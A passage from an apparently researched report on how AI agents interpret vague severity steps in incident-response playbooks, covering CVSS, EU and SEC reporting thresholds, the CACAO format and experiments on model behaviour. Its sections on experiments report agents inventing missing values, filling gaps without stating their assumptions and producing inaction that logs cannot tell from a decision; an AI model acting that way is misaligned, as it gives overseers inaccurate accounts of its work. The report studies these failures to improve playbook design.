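The thresholds between the levels are exact. Anyone who enters the same metric values gets the same score, but assessors do not always choose the same values. Two further groups of optional metrics adjust the score for whether attackers are exploiting the weakness and for the user's environment, such as how much confidentiality matters on a particular system.

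None of this determines how severe the billing copy is. A thief with the service account's password doesn't need a software vulnerability, so there may be nothing for CVSS to rate. The agent may also find a vulnerability on the billing host that has a CVSS score of 9.8 but no connection to the copy. If it then writes "severity: critical" in the incident record, it has correctly rated the vulnerability but not the incident. A high score may make an intrusion more plausible, so it belongs in the estimate of what happened, not in the rating of the harm.

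Incident ratings and vulnerability ratings both use the word "severity", which makes them easy to confuse. A playbook can remove this ambiguity with the instruction "rate the severity of the incident, not of any vulnerability involved".

### Laws with numbers and a law without

Lawmakers have a stronger reason than standards bodies to define severity precisely, because an organisation that doesn't report an incident may face a penalty. Two sets of European rules have replaced much of an open term with numbers, while a US rule has kept its term open.

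The EU's NIS2 directive (2022), a law on the security of important services, requires organisations to report "significant" incidents. It describes these in other evaluative terms, as incidents that have caused, or could cause, "severe operational disruption" or financial loss to the organisation, or "considerable" damage to others. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 adds numerical thresholds for some digital businesses, such as cloud providers, online marketplaces and search engines.

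DORA (2022), the EU's regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms, uses the word "major", and Delegated Regulation 2024/1772 sets the thresholds for it. In the United States, a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires listed companies to disclose a "material" cybersecurity incident.

| Rule | Examples of what it fixes | Examples of what it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
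| NIS2 implementing regulation: "significant" | Direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower; a cloud service completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes | Whether access was "suspectedly malicious"; which disruption is "severe" |
| DORA delegated regulation: "major" | More than 10% of a service's clients affected, or more than 100,000; costs above €100,000; more than 2 hours of downtime for a critical function | Whether access was malicious; how far the firm's reputation has suffered |
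| SEC rule: "material" | Disclosure within four business days after the company decides that the incident is material | The threshold itself |

Suppose the company in the billing case is a cloud provider and a leak of the records would cost it €450,000. If its turnover is €20 million, 5% is €1 million, so the lower NIS2 figure of €500,000 applies and the loss falls short of it. If its turnover is €8 million, 5% is €400,000, so the same loss exceeds the limit and is significant. An agent can easily do this arithmetic if somebody has told it the turnover.

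Unlike a simple limit on records, the regulation also adds up the losses from incidents that have the same apparent root cause and occur at least twice within six months, and it excludes scheduled interruptions and the planned consequences of scheduled maintenance. That exclusion might cover an outage during the migration.

But a cloud provider may not need to calculate the loss. Under another criterion, an incident is significant, whatever the loss, if a suspectedly malicious action has compromised the confidentiality of data connected with the service. The criterion sets no figure, and for the billing copy it depends entirely on how seriously the responder suspects a theft. The company must not wait for proof, because the Commission has decided that suspicion is enough, but it has not specified how much unexplained activity amounts to suspicion.

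DORA has a similar structure. An incident that affects critical services is major if it crosses two of the thresholds. If the billing company were a payment firm and the 40,000 customers counted as affected clients, the incident would cross the client threshold if the service had 300,000 clients (13% affected) but not if it had 500,000 (8%). Successful, malicious and unauthorised access that may lead to data loss is major without a second threshold. Here, too, the responder can look up the number of clients but has to judge whether the access was malicious.

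The SEC's rule relies on a test from American case law, under which information is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The test specifies whose point of view counts, which "assess the severity" does not. An incident that is very serious for a few hundred customers may be immaterial to the shareholders of a large company. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about merger talks, the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. This is close to the decision rule for isolating the billing host, except that the Court named no threshold.

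One reason for leaving the term open is that the same loss matters more to the shareholders of a small company than to those of a large one. The NIS2 regulation addresses this by using a percentage of turnover. Another reason is that harm to a company's reputation is hard to put in figures, and DORA's criterion on reputation contains no figure either.

All of these thresholds govern reporting, not whether to isolate a host. If a playbook author copies "€500,000" from the NIS2 regulation into the severity step, the number has legal authority, but nobody chose it by weighing the harm of a needless isolation against the loss that isolation might prevent. The European rules may also require the company to tell the authorities about an incident within a day, while a responder has minutes to stop a transfer. For the notification step, however, the agent needs exactly these legal thresholds, and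 "notify if significant" is a poor substitute.

### A machine-readable branch

CACAO 2.0 (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) is a standard format for playbooks that software can run. The standards consortium OASIS published it in 2023.

A CACAO playbook is a structured file that divides the work into steps. An action step contains commands, which may be instructions to software or a manual task for a person. Other steps control the order. One type runs several steps in parallel, and another selects the next step based on whether a condition is true or false. Variables carry information between steps.

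In CACAO, the billing line could become a condition such as "the severity variable is at least 3". When the condition is true, the playbook continues to the isolation step. Otherwise, it continues to a step that keeps watching the transfer. Two security teams with different software could exchange this file and take the same branch whenever the variable has the same value. But an earlier step has to set the variable. That step might run a script with fixed criteria, ask an analyst for a number, or send the logs to a language model with the words "assess the severity". The file is valid in each case, so using CACAO doesn't settle whether this incident is a 3.

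A CACAO file can also have a "severity" property, a number from 0 to 100. The playbook's author sets it in advance to describe how serious the conditions that the playbook is for are. A ransomware playbook might have a value of 90 even when the current alert is a false alarm. An agent that mistakes this value for the severity of the current incident would skip the assessment.

One clear advantage of the format over prose is that a reviewer, or a simple program, can find the error when a condition uses a variable that no step sets.

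### What professionals write and what responders do

The evidence so far comes only from the documents themselves, so it can't show whether a playbook author who follows a published framework writes a usable severity step, or what a responder does with that step during an incident. *How Ready is Your Ready?* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2022) is a small study of how people write and use playbooks.

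They recruited twelve employees of two organisations that had not used playbooks before. The participants averaged 10.6 years of experience in digital security. After a 30-minute introduction to each of two frameworks, every participant wrote two playbooks for their own organisation, one on password-guessing attacks and one on the misuse of valid credentials. Each participant used a different framework for each playbook, and the researchers randomised which framework went with which scenario. One framework was the 2012 NIST guide. The other was Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense (IACD), which US government agencies developed with Johns Hopkins University. IACD produces flow charts with an emphasis on automation.

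Three senior security managers from other organisations then assessed the 24 playbooks without knowing who had written them. Two of them independently reviewed ten playbooks, with the third available to break ties, and one manager reviewed each of the other 14.

| Finding by the expert reviewers | IACD playbooks (of 12) | NIST playbooks (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Too little detail for use in an incident | 6 | 5 |
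| Necessary tasks left implicit | 4 | 3 |
| Imprecise language that could delay the response | 3 | 4 |
| Too much automation without a human decision | 2 | 2 |

Nearly half of the playbooks had too little detail to use, although experienced people wrote them for networks and threats they knew. Greater experience didn't appear to make a playbook more accurate. The participants spent an average of 33 minutes on an IACD playbook and 42 on a NIST playbook, and more time might have helped. Stevens and colleagues also point out that the participants were planning around technology their organisations had not yet installed, which may explain some of the missing detail.

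The study didn't measure severity steps separately, and Stevens and colleagues' example of imprecise language is about commands that a technician might send before checking that the workstations can receive them. The study is therefore indirect evidence about words like "significant". One of the implicit tasks is much closer to the billing case. It was missing from a playbook for a decoy account that nobody should normally use, so any login suggests an attack. The reviewer noticed that an administrator might log in periodically to keep the account from expiring, and that the playbook had no step for checking this. Like the billing playbook with the migration, it left out the test that separates an authorised act from an attack.

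The reviewers also worried that several playbooks disabled accounts automatically during a password-guessing attack, which could lock out the administrators who have to respond to it. One reviewer insisted that a person take part in any decision that affects critical services or accounts, but the playbooks often omitted who that person is. The six lowest-scoring playbooks under each framework all lacked essential communication details, such as whom to contact and how to reach them.

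Some of the twelve authors noticed these problems. Five wanted the NIST framework to require finer detail, down to the exact commands, and two thought it did too little to prompt for decisions and branches. But eight considered the IACD step on regulatory requirements the least important, and some of them regarded compliance as somebody else's job. If that attitude is common, the playbooks that agents work from may leave out the thresholds in laws like NIS2.

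In the second part of the study, one of the organisations adopted the highest-scoring playbooks and put in place the security controls they required. The researchers then staged three insider attacks without warning the responders and watched five employees deal with them. Experienced technicians used the playbooks successfully, but the novice struggled. The researchers revised the playbooks and the surrounding organisation after the first two exercises, and novices did better in the third.

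Five people and three exercises are too few to establish how much the revisions helped. The playbooks and the organisation also changed together, so the exercises can't show which change mattered. They do show that a playbook can be good enough for one reader but not for another. A company that judges its severity step by how well its senior analysts handle it may therefore learn little about how a novice or an agent will read it.

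## Controlled experiments on how models fill in vague or missing instructions

When responders tested their revised playbooks in the staged attacks, their organisation had changed too, so nobody could tell which change had helped. Researchers avoid this problem in laboratory experiments by changing a single word or leaving out a single requirement, holding everything else constant and recording what a language model does. The tasks include office planning, travel advice and phone settings, so the percentages don't predict how often an agent will misjudge a data leak. The kinds of behaviour are more likely to carry over, though some are more relevant to assessing severity than others.

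### A middle value

Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation". The model could respond by calling a tool that divides working time among three tasks, in shares that must total 100%. Only the adverb changed between prompts. Tabach tested ten adverbs, from "slightly" to "drastically", with 30 runs each at temperature 0, where a model nearly always picks the most likely next word, and 30 each at 0.7, which allows more variation. Including further runs in which the prompt also stated the current share, the experiment had 6,620 runs.

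At temperature 0, the ten adverbs kept their rough order but produced only five different medians. The model allocated 50% of the architects' time to innovation in every run with "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly". The five strongest words produced 60%, 65% or 70%. "Moderately" produced 45%, less than "slightly", perhaps because the model took it as advice to keep things moderate.

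Merging "slightly" with "marginally" does little harm, since few people could explain the difference. The value of 50% is more surprising. The prompt didn't state how much time the architects already spent on innovation, so the model couldn't calculate a slight increase and gave the middle of the scale instead. Tabach suggests that 50% may be common in training data, or that training may reward moderate answers. However, he didn't test an instruction without an adverb, so the model may give 50% in response to every request for "more". He also had no human participants for comparison, and people might merge the same words.

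An agent that can't tell whether the billing copy is theft may also choose the middle of the severity scale, "medium", because it is the least committal answer, and its rating will look the same as one based on evidence. If the company's threshold for isolation is "high", an undecided agent leaves every doubtful host connected, and if it is "medium", the agent isolates them all. Either way, nobody has compared the harm of leaving a compromised host connected with the harm of isolating a safe one.

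The parallel is imperfect because a model told "slightly more" has to choose an amount, while a model told "if significant" has to judge whether an amount reaches a threshold. Tabach's result makes it plausible that models default to the middle of the scale when they rate severity, but confirming this would require ratings of actual incidents.

### A reading from the current state

In the second part of the experiment, the prompt gave the current share, for example "The current innovation allocation is 25%", and then used one of the same ten adverbs to ask for an increase. Tabach used ten starting shares between 0% and 89%. In separate tests at temperature 0, the starting share accounted for 0.782 of the variation in the ranked results and the adverb for 0.079, so the two figures are not parts of one total.

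The comparison is less dramatic than it looks, because Tabach's main measure is the final share, and an increase from 75% has to end between 75% and 100%. If an assistant always added 5 points for a weak adverb and 15 for a strong one, its final shares would still depend mostly on the starting share. The gap between weak and strong adverbs at each starting share is better evidence that the words themselves lost their effect.

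| Starting share | Median results at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| 0% and 5% | Strong words ended about 40 points above weak ones |
| 50% | Strong words ended 5 points above weak ones |
| 75% | All ten words ended at 80% |

When the starting share was 75%, "slightly" and "drastically" both added 5 points, although an increase of up to 25 points was possible. But at starting shares of 25% or less, the adverb accounted for 65.3% of the variation and the starting share for only 12.5%.

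An agent that rates severity always has some context, such as the alert text, the role of the host and the number of records. It should respond to this context more than to the playbook author's choice between "severe" and "significant". But an author who tries to make the agent less cautious by using a stronger adjective may see no effect, or an effect on only some incidents.

Context can also include a number that shouldn't affect the assessment. The alert for the billing copy might have a label such as "severity: 40", which the detection software assigned before anyone knew about the migration. An agent might adjust that number slightly instead of making its own assessment. Tabach's starting share was always relevant to the request, so his experiment can't show how strongly an irrelevant number would influence the result.

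In all 20 control runs that asked for a specific share, the model set that share. This is a narrow test, because the model only had to copy a number into a tool call. It doesn't show that an agent would correctly apply a criterion like "more than 10,000 customer records", which also takes judgement about the facts.

### No action

At a starting share of 89%, the model made no tool call in 121 of 300 runs at temperature 0 and in 103 of 300 at temperature 0.7. The adverb accounted for nearly all of the difference.

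| Adverb at a starting share of 89%, temperature 0 | Runs without action (of 30 each) |
|---|---|
| "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat", "mildly", "moderately" | 0 |
| "considerably", "substantially", "significantly" | 30 |
| "dramatically" | 29 |
| "drastically" | 2 |

Near the limit, the model usually didn't act when the instruction said "dramatically" but usually did when it said "drastically", although the two words are close to synonyms. When it didn't act, it acknowledged the request in text and typically pointed out that the shares had to add up to 100%. There was no room left for a substantial increase, so it made none. Tabach suggests that the model treated "drastically" as "as much as possible", which still allowed a smaller increase. The median result for "drastically" was 91.2%.

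A severity rating has no comparable limit, because an agent can always write "critical", but the agent may be unable to take the actions that follow. If it rates the billing copy as significant but also has an instruction never to interrupt billing, it may write a sensible paragraph about the conflict and call no tool. In a chat window, a person would read that paragraph and reply. At 02:10 nobody is reading, and software that records only tool calls can't distinguish this outcome from a decision that the copy was harmless. The playbook could avoid this by requiring the agent to call a named person whenever it can't carry out an action.

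### Conventions from training

Models also learn conventions from text about what words mean. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) measured some of these conventions for words about probability. It asked 19 models from six developers to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven expressions, such as "unlikely", "possible" and "almost certain", without describing an event. Each model answered ten times with a number alone and ten times with a number and a short explanation. The paper compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people.

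The models put the expressions in the same order as people and nearly always agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most from people on "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models also disagreed with each other most about this word. People disagree about it too, with some taking it to mean barely above zero and others about fifty-fifty. The models gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people did.

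Asking for an explanation usually made a single model's answers more consistent, but it increased the differences between models. A company that tests one agent may therefore see more consistent ratings when it asks for reasons, and wrongly conclude that the wording has become clear. Explanations didn't always help even within one model. GPT-5.4 nano, a very small model, sometimes put "impossible" near 0, sometimes at 50 and once at 90. Several larger models varied more on "possible" when asked for an explanation, perhaps because explaining brought out more than one meaning.

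These conventions matter when one part of a system passes its estimate to another in words. Petridis and colleagues tested this by giving each model a number, asking for a word to describe it, and then asking in a separate query what number the word stood for. The answer differed from the original number by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and nearly 28 for Llama 3 8B. Answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25 points.

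Even the smallest of these errors can change a decision. In the earlier calculation with a potential loss of 40,000 dollars, isolation was the better action above a probability of 20%. Suppose an investigating model estimates 17% and writes "compromise unlikely", which a second model interprets as 22%. The second model then isolates the billing host without any new evidence. Passing along the number with the word would prevent this.

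Words for severity probably leave more room for disagreement than words for probability, because harm has no agreed maximum. Probability has fixed ends and a meaningful midpoint, and models agreed best on the three expressions for those points. A model will very likely rank "critical" above "high", as it ranks "likely" above "possible", but it can't determine from the order alone which severity level fits the billing copy.

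A second kind of convention concerns what a good answer contains. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 20 requirements that developers might have for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining computer code. They wrote prompts that stated only ten of a task's requirements, then checked whether the outputs met all 20. Most of the checks relied on another language model, which agreed with a human reviewer 95.6% of the time.

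In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its outputs. The models did best on format requirements (70.7%), such as opening with a summary. They did much worse on conditional requirements (22.9%), which apply only in certain circumstances, such as a warning about weather that could spoil a planned activity.

A missing severity standard consists largely of conditional requirements, such as "check the ticketing system if the copy could be a scheduled transfer" or "treat exposed customer data as high even if the service is running". The lower figure is therefore the more relevant one, although advice to tourists is still a distant comparison. Because an agent's training covers headings, clear summaries and polite tone, its incident report may get all of these right and still omit the one check that mattered.

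Yang and colleagues also compared successive versions of the same models. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20 percentage points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For instance, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that a reader could skim. If the meaning of "significant" comes only from an agent's training, it can change when the developer updates the model, even if nobody edits the playbook.

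A company might hope to notice missing requirements by reading some of the agent's reports. Yang and colleagues give a formula for how many it would need to read. Let *q* be the chance that a single report reveals the problem, which is the product of the chances that the requirement applies, that the model violates it and that the reader notices. To find the problem with a probability of 95%, a reader needs

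*N* = log(0.05) / log(1 − *q*)

reports. In their example, a requirement applies to 20% of cases, the model violates it in half of those, and the reader never misses a violation. Then *q* is 0.1 and *N* is 29. If planned migrations explain only one suspected leak in 50, and everything else is the same, *q* is 0.01 and *N* rises to about 300. A company with five suspected leaks a year would wait 60 years for that many.

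Stating every requirement also has a drawback, because models miss a larger share of them when the prompt contains many. When the prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted with one another, but the models overlooked others. A severity step with five or six criteria is much shorter, so the result is a better argument against pasting an entire security policy into the prompt than against writing criteria.

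The main models in this study are now several generations old. A 2026 revision added health advice and lesson planning, with similar results. Models met 25.1% of the unstated requirements almost every time, and compliance with stated requirements fell from 95.0% when there was one to 78.5% when there were 19. Unstated requirements again regressed more often than stated ones after updates (4.3% versus 2.3%). Yang and colleagues report that the pattern also held for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer reasoning model that Google has also since replaced.

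### Facts the agent could have looked up

Training can't supply a fact about one company's plans for the weekend, so an agent has to search for it. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether agents do this, using 205 scenarios built around a simulated iPhone. Each scenario has a simple request and some unstated requirements that the agent could discover by exploring. In one, the user wants to share a pair of wireless earphones with a colleague and listen to a podcast with one earpiece each. Besides connecting the earphones, the agent should combine the left and right channels, correct a skewed volume balance and restart the podcast, which pauses when the channels are combined. Other scenarios involve serious risks, such as deleting old documents at the user's request when some have no backup.

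A language model simulated the phone according to fixed rules, and another checked the outcome against a list of criteria. An agent passed a scenario only if the outcome met every criterion.

| Model | Scenarios passed | Average share of criteria met | Scenarios passed in the catastrophic risk category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 72.7% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 71.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 68.0% | 50.0% |
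| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 67.3% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.3% | 58.4% | 32.1% |

The first four were the best of the 16 models in the test, and DeepSeek V3.1 was the best of those anyone can download. None of the 16 passed half of the scenarios, which were deliberately hard. The researchers' software added complications to each draft until a strong model failed, and the researchers discarded any scenario that every model passed. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how often an agent would mishandle an ordinary request. The agents also couldn't ask the user anything, even though asking was the obvious solution in some cases. Models released since then may well score higher.

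Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which an agent met only some of the criteria but could have found what it needed to meet the rest. Some agents acted on what they saw first without checking a calendar or a device's settings. Others turned on the main function but missed a setting it depended on. A third group changed a setting without considering whether the change should be temporary.

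Each of these has a close counterpart in the billing incident. An agent may have access to the ticketing system but never search it for a migration. It may isolate the host but leave the service account active, so a thief can continue from another machine. Or it may isolate the host correctly but not schedule a review of the decision, so billing stays down even after the database team has explained the copy. Defining "significant" wouldn't prevent any of these mistakes.

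*ACCORD*, a 2026 paper by Jiang, Qian and colleagues, describes similar failures, in which agents act on assumed facts or overlook information within reach. It also describes agents that fail to use evidence a tool has already returned. In that case, a reviewer would find the migration ticket in the agent's own search results, even though the agent's report calls the copy unexplained.

More recent models still do worse when a request comes in a user's own words. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) took 74 tasks for agents that operate a web browser and had a language model rephrase each one as different people might, such as a retiree or a manager with a deadline. The rephrased requests could omit requirements, describe them loosely or add new ones. Across nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the average share of requirements met fell from 0.689 to 0.441. Every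 model lost between 28% and 45% of its original score.

Omissions explain only part of this drop. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the agent tried to do what the user asked but got it wrong. In another 11.2%, the user had asked the agent to stop before a step that the original task required, so the agent lost points for following instructions. The users were also simulated. The study makes it harder to argue that the earlier results merely reflect weak models, but it can't show how much of the loss came from missing information.

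### Invented values and silent assumptions

Sometimes a tool requires a value that isn't available anywhere. *System 1 agents* (2026) compares agents based on large language models with a local type of agent that leaves a missing value for the user to supply. When a request lacked a required value, the language-model agents behaved correctly in at most 5.7% of cases. Mostly they either answered without calling the tool or made up the value. They made up the value in up to 62.1% of these requests, and the most accurate configuration still did so in 27.6%.

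Incident software with compulsory fields creates the same situation. If the agent can't open a ticket without entering the number of affected customers, it may enter 40,000 because there are 40,000 records, even though one customer can have several records. The next reader assumes that somebody counted the customers. An "unknown" option in every such field would give the agent a correct answer to choose when it doesn't have the number.

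Questions with a missing subject produce a milder version of the problem. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) took factual questions and removed the detail that identified what each was about. Five models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time and answered the rest. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions of a question, it was right only with the detail in 97 and right only without it in 20. The severity step similarly leaves out information, and these results suggest that an agent will more often fill it in than ask for it, though a factual question is easier to answer from memory than a question about an incident.

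When agents do ask questions, they may not ask about the missing requirements. In Li and colleagues' browser tasks, the agents asked the simulated users 609 questions, and only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out.

An assumption does less damage if the agent states it. If an agent rates an incident "medium, assuming that this is the planned migration", the manager knows what to check. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such statements in 4,644 runs of 18 models on everyday tasks such as planning a trip. Most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions when information was missing. Qwen and Google models more often filled the gap without mentioning it, for example by planning a journey that required a car for somebody who used public transport. The smaller GPT and Claude models were exceptions, so the developer's name is not a reliable guide to whether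 a model will state its assumptions.

The habits persisted across different sets of tasks, which makes it more plausible that they extend to incident reports but doesn't establish it. Observing a model's habits is more reliable than asking the model about them, because the models' descriptions of themselves matched their most common behaviour on only about half of the 23 habits that Song and colleagues tracked. Instructions changed some habits easily and others hardly at all, so a company whose playbook requires the agent to list its assumptions would still need to check the reports to see whether it does.

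### Why repeated runs may not reveal the gap

One way to find vague lines in a playbook is to run the agent several times on the same incident and look for disagreement. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) recommends something similar for software requirements. In its experiments with older coding models, ambiguous requirements increased variation within a model and between models, so disagreement could indicate ambiguity.

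Agreement among outputs is much less informative than disagreement. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, asked three models to write short programs from descriptions that were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They treated two programs as the same if both gave the same results on a set of test inputs. One description asked for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number, but the original tests expected the largest whole number. Both readings fit the description, but repeating the request never produced the second one.

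When researchers deliberately introduced flaws into the descriptions of 378 simple programming tasks, all ten attempts by a model behaved identically in 50% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw. In 23% to 55% of tasks, the attempts agreed and were all wrong by the original tests, compared with roughly 10% for the unaltered descriptions. In harder programming problems that came with examples of inputs and outputs, the altered wording made little difference to this kind of error. Real descriptions may have different flaws from the ones the researchers introduced.

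By the bound that Richter and Papadakis use, ten matching runs also rule out, at 95% confidence, only alternative readings that would appear in more than about a quarter of runs. Ruling out a reading that appears in 1% of runs takes about 300 matching runs. If a model always reads the instruction the same way, repeating the run will never reveal the alternative.

In the billing playbook, then, an agent could write "not significant, probably the migration" ten times out of ten because it always rates the harm visible so far. This consistency would show that the model has a stable reading of "severity", but the company may have meant the harm that could follow. A second model from another developer might rate the copy differently and reveal the ambiguity, especially since Petridis and colleagues found that models can become more consistent individually while agreeing less with each other. But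 two models may also share the same wrong reading, which the company can detect only by comparing their answers with a rating it has chosen itself.

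## How people and models rate severity on real security records

A company that checks an agent's severity ratings has to compare them with people's ratings. If people disagree with each other, a mismatch between the agent and one of them proves little. Researchers have studied such disagreement most closely for software vulnerabilities, because security staff everywhere rate them with the same published system, CVSS. Rating a vulnerability is a different task from rating an incident, but CVSS gives raters far more guidance than "assess the severity" does, so people given only that instruction would probably agree less.

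### People as the baseline

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who had used CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. Each participant used CVSS version 3.1 to rate four security issues from short descriptions. The study focused on common types of vulnerability and on three metrics that experienced raters had said often caused arguments. Attack Vector records where an attacker has to be, User Interaction records whether someone other than the attacker has to do something for the attack to work, and Scope records whether the attack reaches beyond the authority that governs the vulnerable component.

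| Vulnerability and metric | Most common answer | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat: Attack Vector | Local, about 60% | Network, about 40% |
| Malicious image in a PDF opened in Google Chrome: Attack Vector | Network, about 70% | Local, about 30% |
| Malicious script in a link: User Interaction | Required, 76% | None, 24% |
| Malicious script stored on a web page: User Interaction | Required, 58% | None, 42% |
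| Five vulnerabilities: Scope | Unchanged, about 60% | Changed, about 40% |

Most participants found the descriptions clear, and most rated similar vulnerabilities often at work. But the agreement coefficient for Scope stayed below 0.1 for all five vulnerabilities. The coefficient is 1 when everybody agrees and near 0 when the answers look random.

The official CVSS documents cover several of these cases. They classify the Acrobat attack as local and the Chrome attack as network, and they count visiting the infected web page as user interaction. Many participants therefore contradicted a written rule. About 30% had never read the documents, and only about a quarter consulted them while rating. Those who consulted them came closer to the documented answers, but years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. All the personal factors in the analysis together explained only 12%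 of the variation, so much of the disagreement might remain even if everyone read the documents.

A disputed metric does not always change the severity level. The Acrobat vulnerability scores 7.8 with the documented answers, 8.8 if a rater changes only the attack vector to network, and 8.6 if a rater changes only the scope. All three scores are "high". A rater who makes both changes gets 9.6, which is "critical".

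Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same issues again. The researchers report that 68% of them changed the severity level of at least one of the two. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) were different. Of those, 27 were higher and 24 lower, so the ratings did not noticeably shift in either direction overall.

According to the summary of findings, 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent and 80% still found it useful. In the detailed results, almost half agreed that there was "too much inconsistency", while an overwhelming majority agreed that scores depend on who calculates them. The 85% probably reflects the second, milder statement. Participants could consider CVSS inconsistent and still value it as a common way of explaining severity to customers and as a rough guide to priorities. One liked its questions but not its scores. Colleagues always or often reviewed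 the scores of 55% of the participants, and only 6% never had a review. When an agent rates the billing copy at 02:10 and isolates the host a second later, no colleague reviews the rating before the agent acts on it.

A scoring form, even one with eight fields, does not stop a rater from choosing the severity first and then picking answers that produce it. One survey participant commented that they had arbitrarily picked "physical" as the attack vector so that the total would be low.

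### Accuracy by metric, and why combining models helps so little

Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, gave six language models the descriptions of more than 31,000 published vulnerabilities and asked them to rate each one on the eight CVSS metrics. Half the descriptions were 271 characters or shorter. The researchers withheld each vulnerability's identifier because models that saw it recalled the published rating instead of working one out. They compared the models' answers with the published ratings and with a baseline that always gives each metric's most common value.

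| Metric | Baseline | GPT-5 | Gain from combining all six models (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Complexity | 83.9% | 84.7% | 0.2 |
| Attack Vector | 72.7% | 88.0% | 1.0 |
| Privileges Required | 49.5% | 71.6% | 0.8 |
| User Interaction | 63.3% | 89.0% | 0.2 |
| Scope | 67.8% | 76.7% | 3.1 |
| Confidentiality | 45.4% | 76.1% | 0.8 |
| Integrity | 37.3% | 78.1% | 0.4 |
| Availability | 39.7% | 68.0% | 0.3 |

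GPT-5 was the most accurate model on every metric except Attack Vector, where Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 89.4%. Accuracy on Attack Complexity was high, but answering "low" every time does almost as well. GPT-5 averaged 79% across the eight metrics, but a fully correct rating requires all eight to be right. If its errors were independent, that would happen for only about 15% of vulnerabilities. Errors probably cluster in the same difficult records, which would raise that share, but it can't exceed GPT-5's 68% accuracy on Availability. A rating with one wrong metric may still give the correct severity level.

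Combining the six models' answers improved accuracy only slightly, because the models often made the same mistakes. That left fewer correct answers to outvote the wrong ones. All six disagreed with the published availability rating for 28.7% of the vulnerabilities, so a method that picks one of their answers can be right at most 71.3% of the time. GPT-5 alone reached 68.0%, so such a method could add at most 3.3 percentage points. The researchers trained several types of classifier on the six answers and on how far the models agreed, and kept the best type for each metric. Their average accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 78.6% for GPT-5 alone.

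Jafarikhah and colleagues attribute the shared errors mainly to descriptions that leave out facts, such as which privileges an attacker needs. But longer descriptions did not improve the ratings, and neither did adding the standard codes for the product and the type of weakness. Extra text helps only if it contains the fact needed to rate the metric. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* by Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gives the example of a report about file permissions that change during synchronisation. From the report alone, the attack vector could be local, adjacent or network. Anyone who knows that the program is the desktop client of Nextcloud, a cloud storage service, can answer "network".

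Their experiments also separate missing facts from missing criteria. Pan and colleagues put the official definition of each metric and its possible values into the prompt, after early tests showed that leaving them out made the ratings substantially worse. Three general models still did much worse than a smaller system trained for the task. The definitions didn't identify the product involved or show how trained raters usually apply them.

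Taking the majority of three models' severity ratings would let the billing company catch an occasional mistake by one model, but not a problem caused by all three lacking the same evidence, such as the migration plan.

### When the report tells a story

Published vulnerability descriptions are short and fairly neutral, unlike the reports that a company receives directly. In a bug bounty programme, outside researchers report vulnerabilities for a reward that typically grows with severity, so they have a reason to describe everything a flaw could lead to.

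*Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform. Each report's reference rating was the one agreed on by the researcher who submitted it and the software's vendor. The models were mostly from 2023 to early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Using up to four prompt styles per model gave 30 configurations.

| Result | Best configuration | Worst configuration |
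|---|---|---|
| Correct severity level | 49.6% | 13.3% |
| Score too high | 45.4% | 91.0% |
| Score too low | 7.2% | 47.9% |
| Wrong by two or more levels | 5.0% | 41.6% |

Answering "medium" every time would have been correct for 39.2% of the reports. Some of the worst results came from small models that refused to answer or answered a different question. Further training on other reports raised one small model's accuracy to 56.3%, but the researchers chose the training settings using the same 240 reports, so that figure is optimistic.

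The direction of the errors varied less than their number. Every configuration overrated at least 45% of the reports, although at least one came close to balance by underrating nearly half. The models did worst on the 25 low-severity reports. When the prompt included an example, none of the eight models recognised more than one of them. Part of this is unavoidable, because a vulnerability near the bottom of the scale can hardly be underrated. But a simple word-counting classifier pushed reports into "medium", while seven of the eight models put too many into "high". Feng and colleagues point out that a high rating needs only one plausible way to do serious harm, while a low rating needs reasons to think that no such way exists, which reports seldom provide.

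To find out how the models reached their ratings, the researchers read the explanations for four reports closely. They found three confusions:

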